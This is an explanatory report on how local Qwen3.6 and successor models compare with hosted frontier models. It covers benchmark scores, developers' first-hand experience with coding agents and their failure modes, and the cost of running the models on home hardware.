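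For Terminal-Bench, Alibaba used the public Terminus-2 harness with a 256,000-token context window and a three-hour limit per task. Each task had 32 processor cores and 48GB of main memory, separate from the hardware running the model. The model could write up to 80,000 tokens at a time, and the scores are averages over five runs.

The scores in Alibaba's launch posts are for the released models, whose 16-bit weights don't fit on any consumer graphics card. Willison's setup uses a 4-bit file and a context window of 65,536 tokens. The 4-bit weights are probably a smaller problem than the window, since tests have found that they lower scores by around two points or less. The window is about a third of the size Alibaba used for SWE-bench and a quarter of the size it used for Terminal-Bench, and it's too small to hold a single answer of 80,000 tokens.

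Time is the other constraint. At the 25.6 tokens per second Willison measured, writing 80,000 tokens takes 52 minutes. In three hours the laptop could write at most 276,000 tokens, since reading files and running programs also take time. The 35B-A3B on an RTX 3090 could write about 1.5 million in the same time, so for a long task with a deadline the weaker model may sometimes be the better choice.

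These limits may make little difference when fixing a small bug in a few files, so a result near Alibaba's Verified score is plausible. On long terminal tasks, a home user should expect noticeably less than 59.3%. Harnesses can summarize old parts of a session to make room, but the summary may omit details the agent needs later.

### Independent scores from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks of coding and other skills into one score, the Intelligence Index. The firm has replaced many of these benchmarks during 2026, so scores are comparable only within a row of this table.

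| Index version | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 43.5 | 45.8 | – | – | Claude Opus 4.7: 57, GPT-5.5: 60 |
| 4.1.1 | – | 38 | 52 | – | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 48 |
| 4.3 | 18 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | 20 | 25 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 36, Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) reproduces the firm's April score for the 27B, and another Design for Online page gives the 35B-A3B's. The hosted scores for April come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, the model in Willison's comparison, scored 11 points higher than the 27B and 13.5 higher than the 35B-A3B. These gaps support Willison's doubt that the model that drew the better pelican was the more capable one.

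The 27B was also well behind on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* puts it ten points below Sonnet, which was not Anthropic's largest model. The 35B-A3B's score of 18 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)*, and Doubleword, which hosts the model, identifies the version as 4.3. The model's score has fallen since April because the tests got harder.

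Qwen3.8-27B is a clearer example. In August it scored 52, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The strongest model on version 4.1 in June, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. On version 5, the same Qwen file scores 20, while October's leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. Part of the wider gap is real progress, because Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5. But most of it comes from the change in tests, since Qwen3.8-27B's score fell by 32 points.

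Artificial Analysis (2026) removed tests that no longer separated the best models, such as GPQA Diamond, which it dropped in September. It also gave more weight to private test sets, with the stated aim of preventing gaming. Private tasks or answers now account for 60% of version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With the new tests, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. That open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't yet available. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind the best closed model.

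A good score on the index can also require more output than most owners would wait for. The 35B-A3B generated 160 million tokens when Artificial Analysis tested it, about twice the median for similar models. At 140 tokens per second, an RTX 3090 would need 13 days to generate that many.

### DeepSWE 1.1

DeepSWE, a benchmark by the data company Datacurve, provides the best evidence that SWE-bench makes Qwen3.6 look closer to the strongest models than it is. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't have learned them from a project's public history. The agents work without internet access. A separate program for each task checks what the finished code does, so a solution can differ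 from Datacurve's own.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a June update that kept the same tasks but now grades the submitted code in a clean environment. Datacurve also removed some tests that gave inconsistent results. The models' ranking hardly changed.

The scores below, in percent, come from Qwen's model cards for Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The second model appears there as Qwen3.8-Max.

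| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 60.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0 | 70.0 |

Qwen3.6-27B scores 11 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro and 60 points below it on DeepSWE, where it solves about 15 of the 113 tasks (13.3%).

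The model's small size is not the main reason for its low score. Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's server-only flagship from May, reached just 21.6%. Three months later, Qwen3.8-27B scored almost twice that, though it has the same number of parameters and the same layer dimensions as Qwen3.6-27B. Training could therefore supply much of what the earlier Qwen models lacked.

These are Alibaba's own measurements, and a low score for Qwen3.6-27B makes its successor look better. Alibaba also tested the 27B models in Claude Code, while the public leaderboard uses a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent. The harness can affect the score, and LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a list of published scores, notes that another Qwen model did best in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.6-27B might gain some points in a different harness, but that probably wouldn't close most of the 46-point gap to Opus 4.8.

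### Why newer tests show a larger gap

When two models can solve nearly all the questions on a test, their scores can't be far apart. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.6 are close to that point on GPQA Diamond, where they score 87.8 and 91.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, they score 24.0 and 40.0.

Harder tasks don't fully explain the DeepSWE result, though. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.6-27B solved 1.15 tasks for every one it failed, and Opus 4.8 solved 2.25, a ratio about twice as high. If Opus 4.8's ratio were also twice as high on DeepSWE, Qwen3.6-27B would solve about 42% of the tasks. It solved less than a third of that. This estimate is rough because both tests mix easy and hard tasks, and the Claude scores may come from the uncorrected version of SWE-bench Pro, but the gap is large enough to need another explanation.

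One likely reason is the length of the tasks. Suppose every step of a task has to succeed, one model gets 98% of steps right, and another gets 99.5%. The chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the number of steps:

| Steps | 98% per step | 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

A difference that is hard to notice in a short task can determine whether an agent completes a long one. The formula exaggerates this effect at any given error rate because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that is poor at noticing them will still do especially badly on long tasks.

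Another possible reason is contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The code fixes behind SWE-bench Verified have been public on GitHub for years. A model may reproduce a fix from its training data, or do better on those 12 projects than on other code because it trained heavily on them. Outsiders can't check this directly without Alibaba's training data.

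*How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would developers training on tasks that resemble well-known public tests. Such training is legitimate, although it can raise a model's benchmark score more than it improves its everyday work. The private tests may also be harder.

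Contamination would also have to help Alibaba's models more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because all of them could have learned from the same public code. GPT-5.6 Sol unusually scores higher on DeepSWE than on Pro, which is consistent with it gaining less from familiarity with public projects but doesn't prove that it did.

Results in mathematics are more reassuring and show no sign of general memorization, though they provide little evidence about code. The 35B-A3B scored 90.7 on problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and 83.6 on those from February 2026. If it had mainly memorized the older problems, its score should have dropped much more than other models' scores did. It dropped by 7.1 points, while the scores of the two Gemma 4 models dropped by 11.5 and 12.7.

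The length and difficulty of DeepSWE tasks probably account for most of the gap, and familiarity adds an unknown amount. The type of work matters more to a developer than the cause of the gap. Small repairs in popular Python projects resemble SWE-bench Verified. Building a new feature across an unfamiliar codebase is closer to DeepSWE, and Qwen3.6-27B will probably fail much more often than a frontier model on such work.

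### How much the successors improved

Qwen3.8-27B raised DeepSWE from 13.3% to 42.2%, by far the largest relative gain among its coding results. Qwen's comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 shows a less uniform improvement:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, writing a whole repository | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
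| LiveCodeBench v6, competition problems | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| QwenSWEBench, Alibaba's own coding test | 49.3 | 79.0 | 63.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B beats Opus 4.6 by 15 points on Alibaba's own test but trails it by about 5 points on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench. The outside tests deserve more weight because a company trains its models for the kind of work its internal benchmarks measure.

The same card lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4 for Opus 4.6. The comparison is unreliable because Alibaba tested its own models on the corrected tasks but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

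Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December, raised the DeepSWE score again. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives the model's score as 61.8%, slightly above Opus 4.8's. Qwen4-35B-A3B also beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of the 12 tests Alibaba published. The highest DeepSWE score that LLM Reference lists is 79.0%, which Meta reported for Muse Wonder Full. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.3%.

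On DeepSWE, Qwen4-35B-A3B is within 20 points of the best score. The gap is proportionally much wider on FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks from the AI company Cognition, where Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 16.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. An agent's work has to be good enough for a project's maintainer to accept, and failing any essential check gives a score of zero. FrontierCode covers some of what DeepSWE leaves out, since code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain or ignore a project's conventions.

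FrontierCode is also newer. Alibaba finished Qwen3.6 before DeepSWE 1.1 appeared, but had months to prepare Qwen4 for similar tasks, so part of the rise from 13.3% to 61.8% may be specific to them. Qwen4 also improved on the Intelligence Index, but by less. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, five points above Qwen3.8-27B and three below GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 even at its lowest effort setting.

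### How many months behind

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as:

lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. The table estimates the lag for models that fit on home hardware, using the available matching scores. Some lags could be longer than shown because an earlier closed model may have reached the same level.

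| Local model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | about 6 months |

In the first row, the match holds only for Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B still trailed Opus 4.5 after five months, and its DeepSWE score is too low to match it to any of the leading closed models listed above. The match in the second row is indirect, because yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, to GPT-5.4, and Qwen3.8-27B later scored one point less than GLM-5.2.

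Five or six months is only slightly longer than the lag for open models of any size. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the lag has averaged four months since January, using Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. Epoch AI earlier estimated three months. Many of the open models behind these estimates need a server, such as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

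Home models probably lag further behind on private tests. Open models in general were 8 to 10 months behind on those tests, and the small ones trail the large ones. Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, seven points below the best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. A lag of about a year on unfamiliar, demanding work is a reasonable guess, but no test here covers small models over a long enough period to measure it.

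Qwen3.6 falls further behind with every new release, but an owner can reduce the lag without buying anything by switching to its successors, which run on much the same hardware. A 24GB card that could run Qwen3.6-27B in April can run Qwen4-35B-A3B in December, with the lookup table in main memory.

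## What developers found in daily work

Developers who used Qwen3.6 for weeks mostly agree that it saves them work on small, clearly specified tasks and goes wrong on long, unsupervised ones. Compression and poor settings explain some of the failures, but one of the most critical accounts comes from a developer whose card can run the 27B at 8 bits with the full context window.

### Five first-hand accounts

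Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, described how he uses the 27B in a comment that Willison quoted on 16 June. The next day Alex Ellis, who runs a small company selling server software, published a much longer account, *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026). Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote about the 35B-A3B in *Viability of local models for coding* (Böckeler, 2026) and *Experiences with local models for coding* (Böckeler, 2026). Migdał tried both models. *Local Coding Models are becoming useful* (PWhiddy, 2026), published the day after the 27B came out, covers a single task.

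| Developer | Model and file | Hardware | Harness | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerganov, quoted by Willison | 27B, precision not given | M2 Ultra Mac or RTX 5090 | Pi | Six weeks, almost daily |
| Ellis | 27B, 8-bit, 16-bit cache | RTX 6000 Pro, 96GB | OpenCode | Eight weeks at most |
| Böckeler | 35B-A3B, Q4_K_M | M3 Max, 48GB, and M5 Pro, 64GB | OpenCode and Pi | About four weeks, on and off |
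| Migdał | Both, 8-bit | M5 Max, 128GB | OpenCode | A few trial tasks |
| PWhiddy | 27B, Q3_K_M | – | – | One task |

Gerganov uses the 27B for "small mundane tasks" in the projects he maintains. He calls it "nothing really impressive, but definitely a helpful tool for a maintainer". He would use it more if he didn't spend so much time reviewing other people's code changes, which he apparently still does himself.

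Ellis's team does most of its programming with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. He can paste in one sentence about a customer's problem, leave the agent alone for 5 or 15 minutes and come back to a tested fix. Qwen fell short of his hopes when he used it the same way in OpenCode, and he rejects the popular claim that it is "near-Opus level". He kept it for customers' diagnostic files and usage records, which he won't send to a hosted model, and that work soon paid for the card.

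Böckeler came closest to a proper test, because she ran the same tasks repeatedly. One task was to sort a bar chart and label its axis with cumulative percentages. When she prompted the 35B-A3B by hand, it took 15 minutes of back-and-forth to get the percentages right. In an automated version with no follow-up messages, it succeeded in both runs. Google's Gemma 4 26B did best when prompted by hand but failed all three automated runs.

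Her other main task was to add a chart of countries to a single script of about 450 lines. She gave up on several manual attempts after 8 to 12 minutes. In the automated version, the 35B-A3B failed five of seven runs on the 48GB machine, each time because the country labels were missing. On the 64GB machine, with the same settings, it failed once.

Böckeler wonders whether the larger machine loads more experts. That is unlikely, because the router selects eight experts per layer regardless of the computer's memory. Luck is a reasonable explanation for the gap, since two equally good setups would produce one this large about one time in ten if the second set also had seven runs.

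Migdał asked both models to build a hexagonal version of Minesweeper as a pnpm package. The 27B produced a working package on the first attempt. The 35B-A3B was faster but put everything in one web page instead of the requested package. The 27B also built a landing page for a candle shop in a few minutes, which Migdał considers unremarkable by the standards of frontier models but still practical work.

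PWhiddy asked for a Rust program that draws 10,000 random triangles using the latest versions of two graphics libraries. Most code online uses older versions, so almost any model gets the first attempt wrong and has to work from the error messages and documentation. The 27B model, quantized to 3 bits, completed the task, although PWhiddy had to keep prompting it to continue.

### Two popular posts about other questions

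Gerganov was replying to *Running local models is good now*, in which Boykis (2026) reported that coding agents on a 2022 Mac with 64GB of memory reached about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. The agents used Gemma 4, not Qwen3.6, in LM Studio and Pi. Their tasks included splitting a notebook into five or six Python modules, writing unit tests and starting a small recommendation project from scratch.

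The 75% figure is an impression. Boykis usually judges a local model by how often its answers need checking against a hosted model's, and doubts that the setup is ready for production software. The post is good evidence that small local models in general had improved by June, but it provides little evidence about Qwen3.6 in particular.

*Will It Mythos?*, a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tested the narrower skill of finding security holes. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model, citing its ability to find them. The test used nine bugs that Mythos had found, with the code restored to its state before each fix. Each model had one attempt per bug. It got the name of the file to inspect and simple tools for looking through the project, but no hint about the bug.

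According to the Hacker News discussion of *Will It Mythos?*, the best models that finished the test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found four of the nine bugs. With so few bugs, that score is consistent with a true success rate of about 19% to 73%. Two Qwen models didn't complete every case, which inflated their percentages. The post's answer to whether Mythos is uniquely good is "a resounding, 'Maybe'."

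People often cite the post as proof that the 27B performs better than its size suggests. A follow-up test by the same author is more useful to people who run the model, because it compared versions from 4 to 16 bits. The author reports on Hacker News that any differences in their results were small enough to be chance, but still prefers Gemma 4 31B for this work.

### Which tasks work

Small edits work best when the developer already knows where to make them. Böckeler had good results adding entries to her website, and the 35B-A3B was "often ok" for shell scripts, Python scripts and small changes to existing code. Pointing the agent at a file avoids a search that would use tool calls and fill the context.

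The models can also do repetitive work well. Ellis wrote detailed instructions for adding programs to arkade, his tool for installing command-line software. Following them, the local model added programs faster than human contributors did and tested its own work. In a Hacker News discussion of *Running local models is good now*, a user of a modified 27B recommends it for "grunt work", even across several files, but not for the large jobs that go to Codex.

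Yet Ellis's agent failed at another repetitive job, adding a JSON output option to every listing command in a different tool. It did the first one or two convincingly and even wrote tests, but then couldn't work out how to stop the tool from printing security warnings into the JSON. Each addition to arkade follows written instructions and is independent of the others, whereas this job included a problem that nobody had planned for.

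Ellis calls it a "superpower" when a model can quickly read and explain a codebase, even if it can't write the same code well. The scope of the request still matters. On an RTX 3090, he asked an earlier Qwen model, quantized to 4 bits, to explore his computer "from every angle", and it kept opening files until its context was full. When he asked it to take a quick look and say who used the machine and for what, it gave him a clear report.

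Developers had mixed results using the models for code review. When Ellis's team tried Qwen as an automatic reviewer, it ignored requests to be brief and reported nonexistent race conditions (faults in the timing of parallel operations). A Hacker News user had better results on code with planted bugs, where the 27B found an integer overflow that GPT-5.4 missed. SRLabs, a security consultancy, compared four models on two codebases and found that each caught different kinds of vulnerability. Qwen3.6 covered a broad range but tended to rate problems as severe. It therefore seems useful as a second reviewer, provided someone checks its findings before they are posted to colleagues.

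Every detailed account reports poor results on long, open-ended work. Böckeler had Claude Sonnet plan a game and gave the coding to the 35B-A3B, which started well but failed when the logic became complex. A plan from a stronger model helps with small steps, and she still works this way. But the plan can't cover every difficulty, and the local model has to handle the rest by itself.

Some people do nearly all their coding locally. Böckeler's colleague Jigar Jani uses a 4-bit 35B-A3B on a 48GB MacBook for a real Python and React codebase. He has added tools that help the model search the code, and stresses that a person must review the results. In *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?*, a Hacker News user who has done so describes redesigning a website offline with the 35B-A3B. That user switches to a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for harder work.

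Other developers turned to hosted models. A Hacker News user with a 16GB Radeon card tried several models in Ollama and found that they often announced an action without taking it, a typical sign of a faulty tool-calling setup. The user now prefers a free hosted model. The owner of an older 64GB M1 Max found Qwen3.8-27B too slow and pays for cheap hosted models instead, except for reverse-engineering work that hosted models refuse. Another user replied that a different program runs the model at about 30 tokens per second on the same kind of machine.

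### Endless loops

Ellis asked the 27B model what commands to add to one of his tools. Its first suggestions were reasonable, but then it repeated the same five for at least half an hour, giving them higher numbers each time, while the GPU drew 600W.

A loop like this sustains itself because a model that has written the same list twice is very likely to write it again, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Random sampling can break the loop only while some other token still has a reasonable probability. The harness treats the loop as ordinary output, so it continues until the model reaches a length limit or somebody notices.

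Ellis's colleague Han more often sees an agent get stuck on a task it can't do. The JSON job ended this way:

1. The agent couldn't suppress the warnings, so Ellis told it to write a small proxy program in Python and call that instead.
2. The first version looked plausible but had faulty indentation.
3. The agent tried to repair the file and corrupted it.
4. It then kept complaining that it didn't know how to fix the file, but neither stopped nor asked for help.

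Each failed repair also adds another broken version and error message to the context, which gives the model more bad text to continue from.

Quantization can make looping more common, as Li and colleagues found with one 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B. But the original model also looped, and Ellis's examples come from an 8-bit file with an unquantized cache, so the model evidently tends to loop even without quantization.

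Settings probably also affect how often the model loops. Ellis's team kept Qwen's thinking mode off until shortly before he wrote, and saw more loops after turning it on. His published command sets the presence penalty to 1.1, although Qwen recommends 0 for coding, and limits reasoning to 2,048 tokens. He was still adjusting these values to prevent loops, and doesn't report which of them helped.

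Forum users tend to blame compression for the faults they see. One considers 8 bits the minimum for reliable tool calls, while another is happy with 4 bits up to about 20,000 tokens of context. Quesma, Migdał's company, notes that many Reddit users complain even about 8-bit versions of the successor, Qwen3.8-27B, although the 4-bit version matched the uncompressed model on Terminal-Bench. Some of these users are probably seeing faults that the uncompressed model also has.

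### Invented facts

A model invents a fact when it needs a detail that is neither in its context nor firmly in its weights. It still has to produce a next token, so it generates something plausible, such as a function name in the usual style. The harness passes this on, and later steps use it as fact.

The damage from such errors depends on what checks the output. In PWhiddy's Rust task, the compiler rejected calls that didn't exist in the new libraries, and the agent could correct them, but nothing automatically rejects an imaginary race condition in a code review. Ellis also caught an earlier version of the model reading 27.3K as 273,000 in his usage records, but only because he was checking its work thoroughly. Another time, the model predicted that a customer would leave because they had few functions, when in fact they ran those functions many times a day. He now prefers to use it for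 analysing data and leave the interpretation to people.

Heavy quantization removes some of the model's knowledge. Quesma's *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly* tested the 27B on factual questions and found that versions with 5 bits or more matched the original. Accuracy dropped at 3 bits and fell further at 2, and the model lost the most obscure facts first. Someone who runs a 3-bit file to fit a 16GB card is likely to see more invented details about rarely used libraries.

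The user who redesigned a website offline found that the 35B-A3B couldn't always write code for Wagtail, a less common website system. Putting the relevant documentation in the project should help more than switching from a 5-bit version to an 8-bit one, because the larger file can't supply what the model never learned.

When Ellis asked the model to explore his whole computer, it filled its context and then began to garble names it had read earlier, turning the folder `faas-netes` into `faaned`. That run combined 4-bit weights, a quantized cache and a very long context, so it's unclear which of them caused the errors.

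### Lost instructions in long sessions

One forum user describes how summarizing a long session to save context goes wrong with small models. A file operation in the middle of a task pushes the session over the limit, and the summary then lists the task as complete. The agent continues from that false summary and can no longer check it against the original instruction. The user suggests keeping the first prompt and the last few turns in full, but with a small context window these may take up most of the space.

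This failure comes mainly from settings and memory. Böckeler sometimes managed small tasks with a context window of 32,000 tokens but often needed 64,000. To leave more of the window free, she avoided Claude Code and turned off all optional extensions.

A larger context window doesn't guarantee that a model will follow instructions. The 35B-A3B, running at 8 bits, ignored Migdał's request for a package in a single short prompt. Evidence on quantization also supports this, since Jang and colleagues found that 4-bit models didn't get disproportionately worse as conversations grew.

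Users disagree about how well Qwen follows instructions. One Hacker News user finds Qwen3.6 much more reliable than Gemma 4 31B for agent work and says Gemma often ignores the system prompt. Another finds that, with thinking off, small Qwen models can't consistently return JSON in a given format, while Gemma almost always does. Both could be right, because the first user runs agents that call tools and the second runs fixed sequences of prompts.

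### Overthinking

Böckeler often saw models go in circles while reasoning, repeatedly writing "Wait" or "Actually" and then returning to the same answer. On a local machine, this wastes minutes and fills context the agent needs for code.

When she turned reasoning off in a few automated runs, the results were the same or slightly better and arrived sooner, so she now leaves it off. This is the easiest remedy to try for small edits, but she made only a few runs on short tasks, and Alibaba's agent benchmark scores come from models with reasoning on.

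The harness may also affect overthinking. A reader of Raschka's newsletter switched from OpenCode to Qwen Code with the same 35B-A3B model and found that its reasoning was shorter and more structured. Alibaba makes both Qwen Code and the model, so Qwen Code's prompts may suit the model better.

Quantization doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the direct predecessor, and found many more timeouts with the 16-bit versions than with the quantized GGUF files. The 8-bit and 5-bit files also solved more tasks than the 16-bit GGUF file. But larger files run more slowly, so the 16-bit model may have run out of time without doing more thinking.

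Overthinking persists in the next generation, as Willison found when Qwen3.8-27B drew his pelican.

### Choosing between the 27B and the 35B-A3B

Ellis, Gerganov and Migdał use the 27B, while Böckeler, Jani and the user who replaced Claude use the 35B-A3B. Hardware explains much of the difference. Böckeler's two machines read memory at about 300GB per second, which limits a 4-bit 27B to roughly 18 tokens per second without multi-token prediction. She says the 35B-A3B has the best balance of the models she tried, which didn't include the 27B.

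Migdał is the only one of the five who reports trying both models, and he prefers the 27B because he would "rather generate a third as much code, but of higher quality". His Minesweeper comparison is a single task, but the 27B also scores higher on Alibaba's main coding tests. A Hacker News user who runs many local models describes dense models as smart but slow, and mixtures of experts as fast but prone to mistakes.

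Which one finishes first depends on how long it takes to check the result. If an attempt takes t minutes to generate and c minutes to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average time to an accepted result is:

time = (t + c) / p

Suppose a task needs 6,000 tokens and, purely for illustration, the 27B succeeds 80% of the time and the 35B-A3B 60%. With multi-token prediction on Migdał's laptop, the 27B generates the answer in 3.1 minutes and the 35B-A3B in just under 1 minute.

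| Time to check each attempt | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, with automatic tests | 4.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes, by reading the code | 16.4 minutes | 18.3 minutes |

The faster model is preferable when a test suite or a glance at the screen is enough to check the result. In this example, the better model becomes preferable once checking takes more than about six minutes, as it can when a person has to read the code carefully. The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may make the same mistake every time, as the repeatedly missing country labels suggest, and then speed doesn't help.

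The 35B-A3B suits small edits, scripts and questions about code, as well as machines with limited memory bandwidth. For changes across several files, or work that takes a long time to review, the 27B is the better choice if it runs at 25 tokens per second or more. Below that speed, the wait becomes a problem in interactive sessions, but not for jobs that can run unattended.

### How far to trust these accounts

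Most of these writers want local models to succeed. Gerganov's main project exists to run them, and Ellis sells software to customers who prefer to keep their data on their own machines. These writers are also far better than most people at setting up the models, so a newcomer may get worse results from the same files. Armin Ronacher, another programmer who hopes to use local models, argues in *Pushing Local Models With Focus And Polish* that they are harder to get working than they should be, for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

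Böckeler's careful manual trials ranked Gemma 4 26B first on the bar chart, but the automated runs reversed the order. A writer who publishes the result of a single prompt could easily be reporting a lucky run. Demonstrations such as Minesweeper also start from an empty folder, while most paid programming involves changing existing code.

Reported numbers can also be wrong. Ellis reports 67 tokens per second for the 27B without multi-token prediction. His card doesn't have enough memory bandwidth to run his 8-bit file that fast, so the figure probably comes from a smaller file. In a discussion of *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, someone claims 135 tokens per second on Strix Halo with multi-token prediction. That is several times what the chip's memory allows for the 27B at 6 or 8 bits.

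Enthusiasm doesn't explain the failures these committed users report, however, so those reports deserve more weight than their praise. Ellis bought an expensive card and still advises against giving Qwen long unsupervised work. Böckeler uses the 35B-A3B regularly and finds it "very far away" from larger models as a coding agent. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Running local models is good now* regularly uses the 35B-A3B on a 128GB MacBook Pro but does most work with larger hosted models.

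The accounts are weakest on productivity because none of the five developers timed comparable work with and without the local model. They therefore don't show how much time it saves after review and repairs. Böckeler sees an advantage in the weaker model, because it makes her work more slowly and read the results, while a stronger one tempts her to stop paying attention. A commenter on *Running local models is good now* has seen too many people buy expensive hardware for local models and then hardly use it, and recommends trying the same models on a cheap hosted service first.

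## Cost, privacy and safeguards when the model runs on private hardware

Buying a graphics card to run Qwen3.6 rarely saves money at late-2026 prices. Hosting companies sell access to the same two models so cheaply that a new RTX 5090 would take roughly three to seven years of full working days to pay for itself. Someone who already owns a card pays only for electricity. Privacy and independence from a supplier can also justify buying a card, even when it doesn't save money. But that independence has a downside for everyone else, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model on a private machine.

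### What hosted Qwen3.6 costs

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosting companies, lists both models. It publishes the average price customers pay, which is often well below the posted price because some hosts charge less for input they have already processed and cached. The table shows these averages per million tokens for the hosts with the most traffic. The 35B-A3B figures are from OpenRouter's November listing.

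| Model and host | Input | Output | Input read from cache | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, most used host | $0.047 | $2.04 | 90% | 20 |
| 27B, second most used host | $0.189 | $3.20 | 75% | 232 |
| 35B-A3B, most used host | $0.043 | $0.90 | 77% | 56 |

The most used host for the 27B is slower than Willison's laptop. The second is several times as fast as any home card.

A coding agent reads far more than it writes. If it reads 15 million tokens for every million it writes, each million written, including the reading, costs $2.75 on the 27B at the slow host (15 × $0.047 + $2.04) and $6.03 at the fast one. The same work costs $1.54 on the 35B-A3B.

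Newer models don't necessarily cost more. In late November, OpenRouter listed Qwen3.8-27B for less than its weaker predecessor, with prices starting at $0.035 for input and $1.50 for output.

### Electricity for a million tokens

The electricity needed to write a million tokens depends only on power and speed:

kilowatt-hours per million tokens = watts / (tokens per second × 3.6)

The next table applies this to four setups, assuming electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The RTX 4090 figures come from two owners who commented in the Hacker News discussion of Ellis's post. The Mac Studio row combines the speed TerminalBytes measured for Qwen3.6 with its two power readings for Qwen3.8.

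| Setup | Power | Tokens per second | Kilowatt-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 27B, first owner | 350W | 40–50 | 1.9–2.4 | $0.39–0.49 |
| RTX 4090, 27B, second owner | 275W | 50–60 | 1.3–1.5 | $0.25–0.31 |
| RTX 3090, 35B-A3B | 350W | 139 | 0.7 | $0.14 |
| Mac Studio, 27B | 64W or 291W | 28.6 | 0.6 or 2.8 | $0.12 or $0.57 |

The graphics card figures leave out the rest of the computer and the time spent reading prompts, so the real cost is somewhat higher. It is still well below the $2 to $3 that hosts charge per million output tokens for the 27B. Someone who bought an RTX 4090 for games can therefore save money from the first day.

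Running the 35B-A3B locally saves less because the model is so cheap to host. One company on OpenRouter charges $0.111 per million output tokens, less than the electricity to generate them on the RTX 3090 would cost, but it handles only about 1% of the model's traffic.

### When a new card pays for itself

Graphics cards have become much more expensive during 2026. Digital Citizen's *GPU prices keep rising in 2026* (2026) gives the RTX 5090's launch price as $1,999 but found none below $3,999 in the United States. By September a standard model cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) then recorded a 35% rise in graphics card prices over three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, the cheapest air-cooled RTX 5090 at the retailer Newegg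 in November cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000.

The time needed to recover the price is:

hours = price of the hardware / (hosted price of an hour's tokens − electricity per hour)

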